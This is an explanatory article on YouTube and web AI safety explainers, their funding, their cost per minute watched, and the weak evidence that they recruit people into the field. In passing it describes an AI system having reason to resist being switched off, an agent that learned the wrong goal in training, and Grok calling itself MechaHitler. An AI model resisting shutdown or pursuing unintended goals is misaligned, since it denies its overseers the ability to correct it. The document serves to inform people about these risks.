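# AI safety explainers on YouTube and whether they bring people into the field

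## The three projects and how they are meant to work

AI safety explainers are videos and articles that teach people with no background in the field why advanced AI systems might cause serious harm, and what researchers and governments might do about it. The best-known examples include the YouTube channel of Robert Miles, a British science communicator; Rational Animations, a studio that makes animated videos for YouTube; and AISafety.info, a question-and-answer website that Miles started. Their creators want the public to be better informed, and hope that a small part of the audience will go on to work on the problem.

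AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including loss of human control over them. AI alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Much of what the three projects publish is about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects.

Field-building is work that adds people, skill or money to a field, as opposed to research in it. Opinions differ on whether it is part of AI safety. An earlier version of AISafety.info's *What is AI safety?* listed outreach, communities and education among the field's activities, alongside alignment, governance and forecasting. A newer version says only that people sometimes include such efforts.

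### From watching to working

The videos are meant to recruit people in stages. Someone comes across the topic in a video, often because YouTube recommended it. Most viewers stop there, but some watch the rest of the channel, read an article or ask somebody a question. A few of those eventually apply for a course, career advice or a job. People in the field call this a funnel, and each stage loses most of the people who entered it. A channel with a modest audience can therefore contribute more to the field than a video with a million views, if the right few viewers carry on.

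The chain can also be slow, because the arguments are long and unfamiliar and people rarely make up their minds after one viewing. A person might hear an interview about a forecast, then read the forecast, then watch a dramatization of it, and take in a different part each time. That makes it hard to credit a later career change to any one video.

Not every video tries to recruit. Austin Chen of Manifund, a website through which donors fund charitable projects, lists three ways in which an AI safety video could have an impact:

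- It can introduce people to the topic.
- It can persuade them to act, for instance by changing careers or donating.
- It can inform people who already work in the field.

A three-hour technical interview may do the last of these well and recruit no one. A short animation may introduce a hundred thousand people to the subject without asking them to do anything. Comparing the two by views alone, or by sign-ups alone, would therefore be unfair.

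AISafety.com is one site for viewers who also want a next step. It is a partner of AISafety.info but, despite the similar name, a separate project. It lists self-study courses, funders and communities. Its team explained in *New homepage for AI safety resources* that the old version "basically just threw a bunch of resources at the user", and that they had redesigned it so that more visitors would take a further step towards entering the field.

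### Robert Miles

Miles studied computer science at the University of Nottingham. He came to take AI risk seriously through reading Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest authors on the subject, according to the podcast host Soroush Pour (*Education & advocacy for AI safety w/ Rob Miles*, 2023). His first videos were guest appearances on Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computer science. He then started his own channel, Robert Miles AI Safety, which had 145,000 subscribers when Pour interviewed him in November 2023.

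The usual format is Miles talking to the camera and working through one idea or one research paper. Pour credits him with going much deeper than many other educational resources on alignment, and names three of the concepts he teaches:

- **The orthogonality thesis** holds that how capable a system is and what it ultimately wants can vary independently, so a very intelligent system need not have good goals.
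- **Instrumental convergence** is the tendency of systems with quite different final goals to want the same intermediate things, such as resources and not being switched off.
- **Inner misalignment** occurs when training produces a system that pursues some goal other than the one the training rewarded.

The concepts fit together into an argument. According to the orthogonality thesis, a sufficiently clever machine would not necessarily work out the right thing to do, though many newcomers assume it would. Instrumental convergence explains why a badly chosen goal would be dangerous as well as useless. A robot sent to make tea cannot do so once somebody has switched it off, so it has a reason to resist. Because of inner misalignment, even choosing the right goal may not be enough. In an experiment that Miles covered on the channel, researchers trained an agent on a video game in which the coin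 always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end, because it had learned the wrong thing while scoring well throughout training.

This material is demanding for YouTube, but it suits the viewers Miles wants to reach, who are technically minded, often young, and could plausibly do the research themselves one day. For most of the channel's history, he largely left them to get from interest to application on their own. In 2025 he made a video about careers in AI safety, with a link in the description to the advising service of 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit. That video clearly fits the second of Chen's aims.

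### Rational Animations

Rational Animations is run as a studio, and its founder, who posts on discussion forums as Writer, is also its head writer. A video begins as a script, either original or adapted from an existing essay or story. A narrator, often Miles, records it. Storyboard artists plan the shots, other artists draw the characters and backgrounds, and animators make them move. Sound designers and composers then add the sound and music.

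The studio needs many more people than a one-man channel like Miles's, and its budget is larger. It told Chen and Abramovitch that its grants had come to about $4.4 million, while they roughly guessed that a decade of Miles's work had cost $1 million (*How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, 2025).

The studio's output is more mixed than Miles's. Some videos are technical explainers like his, on subjects such as how researchers look inside neural networks. Others adapt fiction. *That Alien Message*, from a story by Yudkowsky, puts the viewer in the place of a fast-thinking civilization that discovers it is living inside a slower one's computer. A story of this kind conveys an argument about superhuman intelligence without presenting it as one. The studio has also covered topics with no direct link to AI, such as global poverty and why humanity has not met any aliens. People who subscribe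 for these topics will eventually be shown a video on alignment, which is useful for the first of Chen's aims. But because the studio's subscriber count includes them, it does not measure interest in AI safety.

### AISafety.info

Neither channel can do much for a viewer who finishes a video with a specific objection, and AISafety.info grew out of that problem. In 2020, volunteers on Miles's Discord server, a chat forum for his viewers, began building a bot that relayed questions from the comments under his videos to the server, where members could write replies. They called it Stampy, after the stamp collector, a thought experiment Miles had presented on Computerphile.

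As the answers piled up, the volunteers began to organize them. *Student project for engaging with AI alignment*, a call for student helpers, invited participants to write questions and answers on "Stampy's Wiki". These would feed an interactive list of frequently asked questions, meant to be one place to send anybody. In *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship*, the team argued that getting newcomers to the right material took a lot of hard-to-find knowledge, and that ordinary lists of questions are either so long that readers cannot find their question or so short that they do not answer it. Stampy's interface showed a few questions at first and opened related ones as the reader clicked. A search function matched questions by meaning, and readers could ask the editors to write missing answers.

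#### Paying people to write

Volunteers had built all of this in their free time. In early 2023 the team began to pay for writing through what it called distillation fellowships. Distillation means making research or long arguments shorter and clearer without changing their claims. *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship* offered up to five people $2,500 a month for three months of full-time editing, funded by a small organization named Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens. To apply, people joined the Discord server, wrote or improved answers until 6 March, and then submitted a form showing their contributions. The team judged the quality of the answers and how helpful each applicant had been to the other writers, which it measured partly through a points system in which members gave one another stamps.

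The fellowship was also a small field-building effort, because the team thought that writing summaries alongside other learners would be a good way for aspiring researchers to enter the field. A second round ran from July to October 2023 at the same pay. This time the team chose fellows mainly through a three-day "write-a-thon" in June, organized with the research group Apart Research. The best four entries won between $100 and $1,000, and one serious entry picked at random won $200.

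By October 2023 the site had 280 answers live and hundreds more in draft. *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* announced a trial opening on two forums popular with people in AI safety. The team planned a full launch through Miles's channel once the site was ready for a large audience.

The comments were friendly, but some were awkward for a site meant to serve everyone. One reader started at the section for newcomers, where the first sentence said AI systems were growing "increasingly capable", and asked what kind of systems these were and what they were capable of. The team conceded the point and said it would add text and links. It also said that a text for all audiences can leave gaps in its reasoning, run too long, or cover too little to serve as an overview. Another reader found that opened questions cluttered the page and were hard to close. The team agreed, but its developers were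 volunteers and the redesign still needed someone to lead it.

#### What the site covers, and how it could do harm

AISafety.info covers a narrower subject than its name suggests. *What is this site about?* limits it to dangers on the scale of human extinction, from future systems that can outsmart people and act in ways nobody intended. Criminals using a chatbot fall outside that scope. The editors say they want to inform readers about the risk and do not advocate any particular policy, and that they try to represent all the major positions where researchers disagree.

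AISafety.info's 2023 funding request, *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, also describes how the project could go wrong. The site might never be good enough to justify a full launch. Or it might succeed in spreading the views common among AI safety researchers, and people might make bad decisions as a result. Those views might turn out to be wrong or badly framed, or readers might absorb only half of the argument and become convinced that AI will be enormously powerful but not that alignment is hard. Those readers might well conclude that they should build it first.

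That second worry applies to any explainer in this field, and the layout can make it better or worse. Longterm Wiki's *AISafety.info* preserves a copy of the site's front page from 20 March 2026. The page opens with the claim that smarter-than-human AI may come soon and could lead to human extinction. Under "I need more arguments" are four headings, on the speed of progress, the possibility that AI systems will have goals, their capacity to defeat humanity in a conflict, and the worry among experts. None of them mentions the difficulty of alignment. Alignment research appears further down, among the advanced sections.

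#### The chatbot

Written answers cover common questions, and the team built a chatbot, also named Stampy, to handle the rest. An early prototype was an entry for a $5,000 prize that a forum user offered for a program able to discuss AI safety (ArthurB, *Speed running everyone through the bad alignment bingo*).

The Stampy chatbot uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up documents before a language model writes an answer. The developers collect papers, books and blog posts on alignment and cut them into short passages. The program finds the passages closest in meaning to a user's question and gives them to the model with instructions for citing them. The model then writes a summary with links to the sources. According to AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*, a human-written answer takes precedence wherever one exists. On the same page, the developers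 admit that the chatbot will sometimes make things up and advise readers to check the links. The early version ran on OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, according to a developer's comment on *AI Safety Chatbot*. By the summer of 2024, the chatbot ran on Anthropic's Claude.

For *Stampy chatbot usage recordings*, a reviewer for the project watched screen recordings of chatbot sessions from June to early August 2024. Much of the early traffic was developers running tests. Many outside visitors scrolled around and left. Some picked a suggested question and seemed to read the answer, but fewer went on to a second, which the reviewer took as a sign of very casual interest. A handful asked sincere questions. One asked why a superintelligent AI would not simply change its own objective. Another, a game programmer "considering jumping ship to work on AI safety", asked for advice and got a reply that the reviewer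 found satisfactory.

The chain is meant to reach people like that programmer, but the recordings cannot show what happened next. They did reveal some faults in the site. When a visitor typed out "What is instrumental convergence?", the site gave a machine-written answer, although it already had a human-written answer to that question. Asking whether AI will kill everyone produced an error message.

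#### Traffic and money

AISafety.info had about 15,000 unique visitors in a 30-day period in 2023, according to a comment on its funding request by Steven Kaas, who led the fellows. He warned that the number was weak evidence of longer-term traffic. Elsewhere, the team put the figure at about 20,000 a month across the site's various addresses. When a forum user asked how many of these people ended up wanting to get involved, the reply covered only traffic.

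In the same request, the team listed its grants. For the writing fellowships, it had received about $46,000 from Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens and $54,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), an effective altruism grant fund that has also paid for much of Miles's work. Five fellows on full pay cost $37,500 a round, so the two grants roughly covered the team's 2023 fellowships. Lightspeed Grants had offered $75,000 for a further fellowship but had not accepted a larger application to pay software developers. The team had also applied to Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which made the main grants to Rational Animations.

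The project later ran short of money. "Stampy is about to die," the team wrote in an undated appeal on the donation site Every.org. The team usually spent about $12,000 a month and had cut that to $6,000 by keeping only a skeleton crew. It sought $40,000, enough for three or four months, and promised to finish a video with Miles and an improved chatbot that would satisfy the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organization Yudkowsky co-founded. A February 2026 copy of AISafety.info's *Stampy's AI Safety Info* shows $375 raised from five supporters, enough for about two days of work at the reduced rate.

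Stampy was still running in spring 2026. Alignment Research Feed, a site that collects new writing on the subject, lists an AISafety.info article on representation theorems dated 26 February 2026. Longterm Wiki's March copy of the front page prominently displays the chatbot, under a warning that it can be inaccurate, and a three-minute survey to help the team set its priorities. It is unclear whether anyone has been paid to maintain the site since then. A May 2026 copy of AISafety.info's *Keep Stampy Alive* shows a total of $395.

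## Audience, funding and cost per minute watched

The two YouTube channels reach far more people than AISafety.info, and Rational Animations has the larger following. It had 351,000 subscribers on 21 April 2025, according to vidIQ (2025), a company that tracks YouTube statistics. By 17 August 2026 it had 470,000 subscribers and 34.2 million total views, according to OutlierKit's *Rational Animations YouTube channel analysis*. About a sixth of those views went to one video on Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical simulation with no direct link to AI.

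The latest subscriber count for Miles's channel is 145,000, from November 2023, when his most popular video had about 600,000 views. In September 2025 he reported that people had spent 773,130 hours (46.4 million minutes) watching his channel. That total excludes his appearances on Computerphile, which probably account for most of the time people have spent watching him.

### Grants

Miles has worked on little money. He paid for his early videos himself and began asking for grants in about 2018. The LTFF gave him $39,000 for video work in 2019, $60,000 in 2020, $82,000 in 2022 and $121,575 in 2023, about $300,000 in total. He had thought the total was higher, and after looking it up he concluded that he was "not good at asking for money".

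Rational Animations had received $4,395,132 by September 2025, more than fourteen times as much. Most of it came from Open Philanthropy:

- In 2021, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling $285,000.
- In May 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended another $1 million.
- In February 2024 came a two-year grant, which Open Philanthropy first listed at €2.74 million, or about $2.98 million. The amended record, Good Ventures' *Rational Animations* (2024), halves it to €1.37 million, or about $1.5 million. Good Ventures is the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money.

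These add up to about $2.78 million. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that later collapsed, gave $400,000, which leaves about $1.2 million from other sources. The 2024 grant should have lasted until about February 2026. The studio was still releasing videos in July 2026, but it is unclear how they are now funded.

### The 2025 cost-effectiveness study

On 12 September 2025, Chen and Abramovitch published an attempt to compare AI safety channels by the cost of reaching their audiences. Its subtitle, *Early work on “GiveWell for AI Safety”*, refers to GiveWell, a charity evaluator known for publishing its calculations. Marcus Abramovitch, who did most of the measuring, recommends grants for Manifund, Chen's organization.

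Manifund funds AI safety videos, so it had a stake in the study's results. In an introduction to the study, Chen wrote that videos were among Manifund's most popular projects and that it might do more of them, for instance through a fellowship at Mox, a venue in San Francisco. In its pitch for the fellowship, Mox proposes paying twenty creators for three months and cites a yield of about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar (a viewer-minute is one minute of video watched by one person).

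#### Minutes and dollars

Abramovitch wrote a program that looked up the views and length of every video on a channel. He estimated watch time by multiplying the two and assuming that the average viewer watched 33% of a video, a share he took from conversations with creators. Where creators sent him their own watch-time figures, he used those instead.

Abramovitch counted equipment, editing, salaries and the value of unpaid work as costs. He argued that creators could otherwise look efficient for a while by not paying themselves. For example, Drew Spartz, who runs the channel AI Species, had spent $100,000 on videos and about a year of his own time. Abramovitch valued that year at $100,000, for a total cost of $200,000.

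Abramovitch then subtracted any advertising and sponsorship income from each show's cost. The interview podcast Cognitive Revolution had cost an estimated $750,000 over two years and earned $500,000, so he counted only $250,000. This is a fair way to credit a show that people want to watch, but it gives odd results as a show approaches profit. With $700,000 in revenue, the podcast would have looked five times as cost-effective, although a donation to it would not have bought any more viewing. Abramovitch acknowledged that the podcast "somewhat breaks my formulas".

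#### Adjusting for quality

A minute watched by a computer science student may matter more to the field than a minute watched by someone half asleep. Abramovitch therefore multiplied the minutes by three ratings to get quality-adjusted viewer-minutes (QAVM):

*QAVM = views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm*

- **Qa, quality of audience,** is 1 for a person picked at random from the world's population. It rises with a viewer's influence, resources or ability, and usually falls between 1 and 10. An audience consisting only of the US president might rate a billion.
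- **Qf, fidelity of message,** covers how important the message is and how well it gets across. The average Robert Miles video scores 1. If the rater would trade four minutes of another video for one minute of Miles, the other video scores 0.25.
- **Qm, alignment of message,** runs from −1 to 1 and measures agreement with the rater's own aims. A rater who most wants viewers to change careers, and values a call to pause AI half as much, would give a video making that call 0.5.

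If 100,000 people start a 15-minute video and watch a third of it on average, the video gets 500,000 viewer-minutes. Multiplying that by an audience rating of 4, a fidelity of 0.5 and a factor of 1 for full agreement with the message gives 1 million quality-adjusted viewer-minutes (QAVM).

Abramovitch found the best value in AI Species, Cognitive Revolution and well-made videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Good channels produced roughly 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer minutes (QAVM) per dollar. Rational Animations came eighth, with or without the quality ratings, because its budget, by his account, exceeded those of all the other channels combined.

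For comparison, he estimated that a dollar would buy about 10 minutes of viewing by paying people the average world wage to watch, and about 8 minutes through YouTube advertising. A Super Bowl advertisement would yield about 24 QAVM per dollar after a threefold adjustment for its American audience. All three figures are far below the 150 to 300, but only the Super Bowl figure includes any quality adjustment, so the other two are not directly comparable with that range.

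### What a minute of Miles costs

The study's first figures for Miles were 31.6 million viewer-minutes and $1 million, or about 32 minutes per dollar. Both numbers were estimates, because Abramovitch had not managed to reach him. After publication, Miles replied in the comments that the study had understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12.5 to 14.8.

Viewing time explains part of the gap. People watched 46.4 million minutes on Miles's own channel, almost 50% more than the estimate. If the program had the view counts and video lengths right, his viewers watch nearly half of a typical video instead of a third. Miles also ran a modified version of the program on his Computerphile videos about AI, which added 97.3 million minutes and brought the total to 143.7 million. Leaving out his earliest Computerphile videos, which he made before anyone funded him, lowers the total to 121.2 million.

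The rest of the gap came from the cost estimate. Abramovitch assumed the roughly $300,000 in grants covered three years, then applied that rate of $100,000 a year to a decade, for a total of about $1 million. Miles objected that he had never received anything near that much. Chen replied that the figure was meant to include the income Miles gave up by working without pay.

The result depends heavily on which minutes and which costs go into the division:

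| Minutes counted | Per dollar, counting only grants (about $300,000) | Per dollar, counting Miles's time ($1 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 31.6 million (the study's estimate) | 105 | 32 |
| 46.4 million (his own channel) | 155 | 46 |
| 121.2 million (plus later Computerphile videos) | 404 | 121 |
| 143.7 million (plus all Computerphile videos on AI) | 479 | 144 |

The figure of 479 is too generous. Computerphile has its own production costs and had an audience before Miles appeared on it, but the calculation credits him with all the viewing and leaves out the filming costs. It also values his unpaid years at zero, which Abramovitch did for nobody else. However, $1 million is probably too high. It assumes ten years of full-time work at the salary Abramovitch used for Spartz, and a commenter pointed out that some of the grant money went to Miles's other field-building projects.

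The fairest range for his own channel is therefore 46 to 155 minutes per dollar, before adjusting for who was watching, and even the low end is higher than the study's figure.

Rational Animations probably does worse on this measure. Its costs came to about one dollar for every five views in September 2025, and its recent videos run to about twelve minutes. If viewers watch a third of each video, a dollar buys roughly 20 minutes, or fewer because short clips make up 27% of its views. Those minutes would have to be several times as valuable as Miles's to make up the difference. Some people who would never sit through a lecture may well watch an animated story, but watch time doesn't measure how much that is worth.

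### AI in Context

A newer channel suggests that expensive videos can still be good value. AI in Context belongs to 80,000 Hours, the career advice nonprofit, and its presenter is Aric Floyd, a former actor. Its first long film, released in 2025, tells the story of AI 2027, a scenario in which AI progress runs out of control within a few years. The second is about an episode in which Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself MechaHitler. 80,000 Hours (2025) published the results of both that December:

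| | AI 2027 | MechaHitler |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Reported cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |
| New subscribers | about 197,000 | about 50,000 |

In the units used above, the first film got about 525 minutes per dollar and the second about 145. The first result is higher than any figure for Miles, and the second is close to the top of the range for his own channel. Chen had expected cheap, quick videos to get more minutes per dollar, and took the first film as evidence against that.

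The success was hard to predict. The team had hoped for 15,000 to 50,000 views. Before the second release, Chana Messinger, who leads the video work at 80,000 Hours, warned people to expect "a lot of regression to the mean". Both films took about 450 hours of staff time and had similar production values, but the second cost more than three times as much per hour watched. The team guessed that this was because people shared it less, its story trailed off and a second film from a new channel is less of a novelty.

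The first film also had help that an independent creator would lack. 80,000 Hours promoted it in a newsletter to 500,000 people, and the team kept testing new titles and thumbnails after launch.

80,000 Hours estimates that an hour of watching is worth between 1/3 and 1/300 of an hour spent reading its website, a hundredfold range that leaves a lot of room for error. It thinks viewers are less engaged than readers and less often the people it most wants to reach, though they are also less likely to have found the organization without the films. At the low end of the range, the films cost $33 and $117 for the equivalent of one hour of reading, which 80,000 Hours still considers cheap compared with some of its other programs.

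### Are longer videos worth more?

The formula treats an hour watched by one person as equal to a minute watched by each of sixty people. Several commenters doubted this, since the first minute of an unfamiliar argument probably has more effect than the hundredth. One of them would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long discussion.

Under the formula, 3.3 million people watching for an hour would be enough to match the 100 million. Abramovitch was unsure about 4 million but confident that he would choose 5 or 6 million. His preference therefore implies some discount for length, though he considered it small enough to ignore. He argued that people seldom act on something they watched for less than a minute, and that those who make large career changes often spend one to three years with the ideas first.

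Advertising prices give some support to both sides. Spartz earned about $7 per thousand views on a 40-minute video and $4 on a 10-minute one, so four times the length brought in less than twice the money. But views of short clips earn a tenth to a hundredth as much as views of long videos, which Spartz took as a sign that short clips have little influence on viewers. Advertisers pay for sales, though, and a viewer who ignores a sponsor might still remember the video's argument.

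Michael Dickens, one of the commenters, recalculated the ranking by views per dollar. Michaël Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217, followed by AI in Context with 36, AI Species with 35, Miles with 7 and Rational Animations with 5. AI in Context does well by either measure, but the case against short clips depends on counting minutes. Miles's low position depends on the disputed $1 million. If only his grants counted as the cost, he would get about 23 views per dollar, the same as Cognitive Revolution.

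### Rating the audience

Abramovitch rated Miles's audience 12 and Rational Animations' audience 4. The main evidence was an informal poll of about 50 people, mostly at Mox and a social event in San Francisco. All of them named Miles first when asked about AI safety YouTubers.

Trazzi, who also runs the podcast The Inside View, thought the gap was too large. He argued that people would remember Miles before an animation studio because Miles was the earliest AI safety YouTuber and shows his face on screen. Abramovitch answered that Miles's rating should, if anything, be higher, because many of his viewers came from Computerphile and are young, technical and fond of difficult problems.

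That is a good reason to rate Miles's viewers above average, but it hardly shows that the number should be 12. The poll also measured who was memorable to people already close to the field, so a channel could have an excellent audience elsewhere without anyone at Mox mentioning it.

The fidelity rating widens the gap further. Miles scores 1 by definition, and no other channel scored above 0.5. For raters who agree equally with both messages, a minute of Miles's videos therefore counts at least six times as much as a minute of Rational Animations. Changing the rater can matter even more. Abramovitch's ratings for Trazzi's YouTube channel multiplied to 0.2, and Trazzi's own multiplied to 2.7, more than thirteen times as high. Trazzi had an obvious interest in a higher score, but the method doesn't show whose ratings are more accurate. Abramovitch encouraged readers to copy the spreadsheet and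 enter their own.

### Errors in the data

Some of the study's mistakes were factual. It credited Trazzi's TikTok clips with about a tenth of their real watch time. With the correct watch time and Abramovitch's cost figure of $26,000, the clips produced about 160 viewer-minutes per dollar instead of 18. Trazzi wanted to count only the $8,000 he had spent from a Manifund grant, but Abramovitch insisted on including the earlier unpaid weeks, as he had for everyone else.

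The entry for the Future of Life Institute's podcast used the 17 million views of the nonprofit's whole channel, but Trazzi counted about 1 million for the podcast itself. He also doubted that people watch a third of a long interview, since viewers of his own most popular podcasts watched 12% on average.

Trazzi had asked for a delay before publication and offered to help with the data. Chen explained that the two men were working on it part-time and preferred to publish early and correct mistakes in public. That is defensible for a first attempt, but errors of this size can move a channel from the bottom of the ranking to near the middle. The broad finding that video can be a cheap way to get attention is more reliable than the order of the channels.

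### What the next dollar buys

A donor choosing between channels needs to know what additional money would achieve, but Abramovitch acknowledged that he had measured averages. A channel's average includes old hits that a new grant cannot buy again. Its old videos also keep getting views at almost no cost, which favours older channels.

Liron Shapira, who hosts the debate show Doom Debates, objected that the method penalizes young channels, since most of his show's value lay in its chance of growing. Abramovitch replied that every creator would predict growth and that past results were the fairest basis for comparison, but he advised funders to look at growth separately.

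AI in Context comes closest to showing how the return on additional money can differ from the average. Its average across both films is about 325 minutes watched per dollar, but the second film got less than half of that, even with the experience and subscribers gained from the first. It is unclear whether more money would lead Miles to make more videos at all. Rational Animations spends mainly on artists' work, so a larger budget would more predictably pay for more animation, though people might not watch it.

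One commenter compared QAVM to counting the mosquito nets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents. Abramovitch largely agreed. He wrote that he wanted to buy thought, career changes, protests and letters to the government, and was using viewing time as a stand-in for them.

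## Whether viewers join the field or act

There is far less evidence of career changes and political action than of viewing time. Some people in AI safety say videos brought them into the field, but nobody seems to have published a count.

### What people in the field remember

In Abramovitch's informal poll of about 50 people, mostly at Mox, three said they work in the field because of Miles's videos. This doesn't measure the share of the field that Miles recruited, because Abramovitch messaged only four of the 50 knowing they work in AI safety, and it is unclear how many of the others do. Abramovitch asked about favourite creators and viewing habits, so others may have had a similar story and not mentioned it.

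Asking around at Mox also misses everyone who watched Miles for years and then went into other work. And it can't show what those three people would have done without the videos. Someone who would sit through a lecture on inner misalignment might well have come across Yudkowsky's essays a year later.

Trazzi thought the poll favoured Miles because he was the earliest and most recognizable AI safety YouTuber. He also suspected Abramovitch of reasoning backwards. Even if everyone a funder most wants to reach watches Miles, most of Miles's viewers may not be people the funder wants to reach.

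Trazzi has also met people from AI safety organizations and from MATS, a research training program, who told him they discovered the subject through his podcast. Drew Spartz of AI Species wrote that "a large chunk" of people in AI safety cite Miles as their entry point, but gave no number. These accounts are good evidence that a video can start a career in AI safety, but they are almost no help in estimating how often that happens.

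The figure closest to an estimate is a guess by Oliver Habryka, one of the LTFF's managers, in the fund's *September 2020* grant report. Explaining a $60,000 grant to Miles, he wrote that it "would not surprise me" if more than 15% of the people introduced to AI alignment in the past year had discovered it through Miles's channel. The only figures he gave in support were view counts, which had risen from about 20,000 per video to more than 100,000, and he was very unsure how much engagement those views represented. His guess also concerned everyone introduced to the topic, most of whom presumably never worked on it.

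Habryka thought there was at least a 5% chance that adding more people to the field at that point was harmful, because fast growth might make the field harder to coordinate and might attract people without the background to contribute much.

### Surveys of newcomers

A survey asking people in AI safety where they first heard of the field could improve on Habryka's guess, but no such survey appears to have published the share who first heard of it through video.

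The closest evidence comes from a questionnaire that AI Safety Support, an organization that helped people enter the field, circulated in early 2021 among people interested in AI safety. In a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, a former staff member estimated from the timing of the responses that half the respondents came from Miles's audience. The sample was small, with about 120 people from industry and academia answering the question about what would help them. The estimate is also only about how people found the questionnaire, and some of them may have entered the field by another route and merely followed Miles. Still, they were interested enough to answer questions about working on AI safety, which is better evidence of a valuable audience than name recognition at Mox.

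Apart Research's survey, *Your specific attitudes towards AI safety*, asked for people's "first exposure point", which the group planned to compare with respondents' later views. The group said it expected to publish the results, but it doesn't seem to have published a figure for video.

There is more data on how people discover effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 167 people answered "Other" when asked where they had first heard of the movement. Seventeen of them mentioned YouTube, including nine who meant French channels. Respondents who chose one of the listed answers may have seen videos as well. YouTube may matter more to younger people. *Empirical data on how teenagers hear about EA* covers 63 British teenagers who had joined the author's educational programs and already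 knew of effective altruism. YouTube and TED talks mattered more to them than the author had expected.

Neither result applies directly to AI safety, because a computer science student can go from Miles's channel to alignment research without hearing of effective altruism. The answer options can also hide the role of video. According to 80,000 Hours, 59% of respondents to the movement's 2024 survey said that 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved. That answer covers the organization's website, podcast, job board and advising service as well as its videos.

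### Emails to legislators

Some channels ask viewers to take actions that can be counted. In May 2025 the YouTube channel Siliconversations released a video asking viewers to email their elected representatives about AI risk, using a tool made by the campaign group ControlAI. The channel called this a "17-second trick" in the video's title. Trazzi reported that the video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views.

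AI in Context's film about AI 2027 gained about 2.2 subscribers per hundred views, and Trazzi's most popular TikTok clip gained 0.8 followers per hundred. Siliconversations got viewers to write to a politician at a higher rate than either, even though writing takes more effort than subscribing or following.

Rational Animations also made a video with ControlAI, which drew about 1.4 million views. At the same rate, it would have produced 35,000 emails. Trazzi, who had spoken to people at ControlAI, reported that the video produced far fewer emails than the Siliconversations video but gave no number. If the total was below 2,000, fewer than one view in 700 led to an email.

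Trazzi's explanation is that Siliconversations was "relentless". Emailing was the whole point of the video, whereas he described the other video as a general piece about AI risk with a link for anyone who wanted it. That is plausible, but the audiences were different too. A small channel's viewers are more likely to be regulars who trust the presenter, while a video with 1.4 million views reaches many strangers. People who click on a title promising a quick trick may also be more willing to try one. Someone would have to release otherwise similar videos with and without the request to email to isolate its effect.

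The emails are still the best evidence here that a video made people act, since few of the senders would have used ControlAI's tool that week without being asked. Their influence on legislators is less certain. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours encourages people to contact their representatives, but in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (2026) he says that politicians take "personal, effortful contact" very seriously, and an email that takes 17 seconds is hardly personal or effortful.

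### From an email to a career

Emails are a poor measure of career changes. Anyone can send one the evening they watch a video, but moving into AI safety takes skill, money to live on and often years of reading. Ranking videos by how many people did what they asked would favor videos with easy requests. The Siliconversations video could rank above Miles's videos by generating thousands of emails, even if it recruited no one and Miles recruited a dozen researchers. Trazzi made a similar allowance for Rational Animations, whose much larger audience might later do useful things that would be hard to trace.

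80,000 Hours is in a better position than most to trace viewers who join the field, because it makes videos and also helps people find jobs. It knows of 142 people who found a position through its job board in 2024, but has no comparable figure for its films. In *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (2025), Chana Messinger wrote that the team lacked good data on who was watching or whether the films changed anyone's behaviour. The team wanted viewers to do something with what they had learned, but wasn't sure what. When a reader asked how it judged success, Messinger called this the team's biggest open question.

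Miles's 2025 careers video should be easier to evaluate, since it sent viewers to the 80,000 Hours advising service, but there seem to be no public figures on how many applied. Even a surge in applications would be hard to interpret, because extra applicants would mostly compete for the same calls. The service received 9,444 applications in 2024 and held 1,317 calls, and 80,000 Hours says staffing is the main limit on its growth. The video would help if its viewers were more promising than the applicants they displaced, or if they found work without a call.

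Between 2023 and mid-2025, 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships. The campaigns generally met or exceeded expectations. But an analysis in the second quarter of 2025 suggested that they were not attracting especially promising users cheaply enough, and the organization cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to about $1 million.

This should caution anyone who judges videos by the cost of attention, because the campaigns had looked good until somebody examined who was responding. It applies less to Miles, because people who watch a lecture on alignment have chosen the subject, while a sponsored message interrupts a video about something else. 80,000 Hours seems to recognize this difference, as it planned to invest more in its own content, starting with video.

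### Before-and-after surveys

The Existential Risk Observatory, which informs the public about existential risk, has tested whether videos and articles change what people believe. In December 2022 it ran ten surveys through the survey platform Prolific, each with 50 American or Dutch participants. Participants listed the events they thought could cause human extinction within a century and estimated the chance that AI would do so. They then watched a video or read an article and answered again (Otto, 2023, *Paper Summary*).

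On average, 40% of participants moved AI up their list or added it, though results for individual items ranged from 26% to 64%. The average estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had a larger effect than articles. The three videos were a clip of Elon Musk, a CNN segment about Stephen Hawking's warnings, and one by PewDiePie, a YouTube entertainer. Nobody tested a video by Miles or Rational Animations.

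The Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven new items, including television interviews with the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus. Depending on the item, between about 30% and 52% of participants ranked AI higher, and average concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a 0–10 scale. Longer videos did slightly better, which fits Abramovitch's view of length, but the pattern was weak. Each item had only 50 participants, so the gap between the best result (52%) and the runners-up (48%) was two people.

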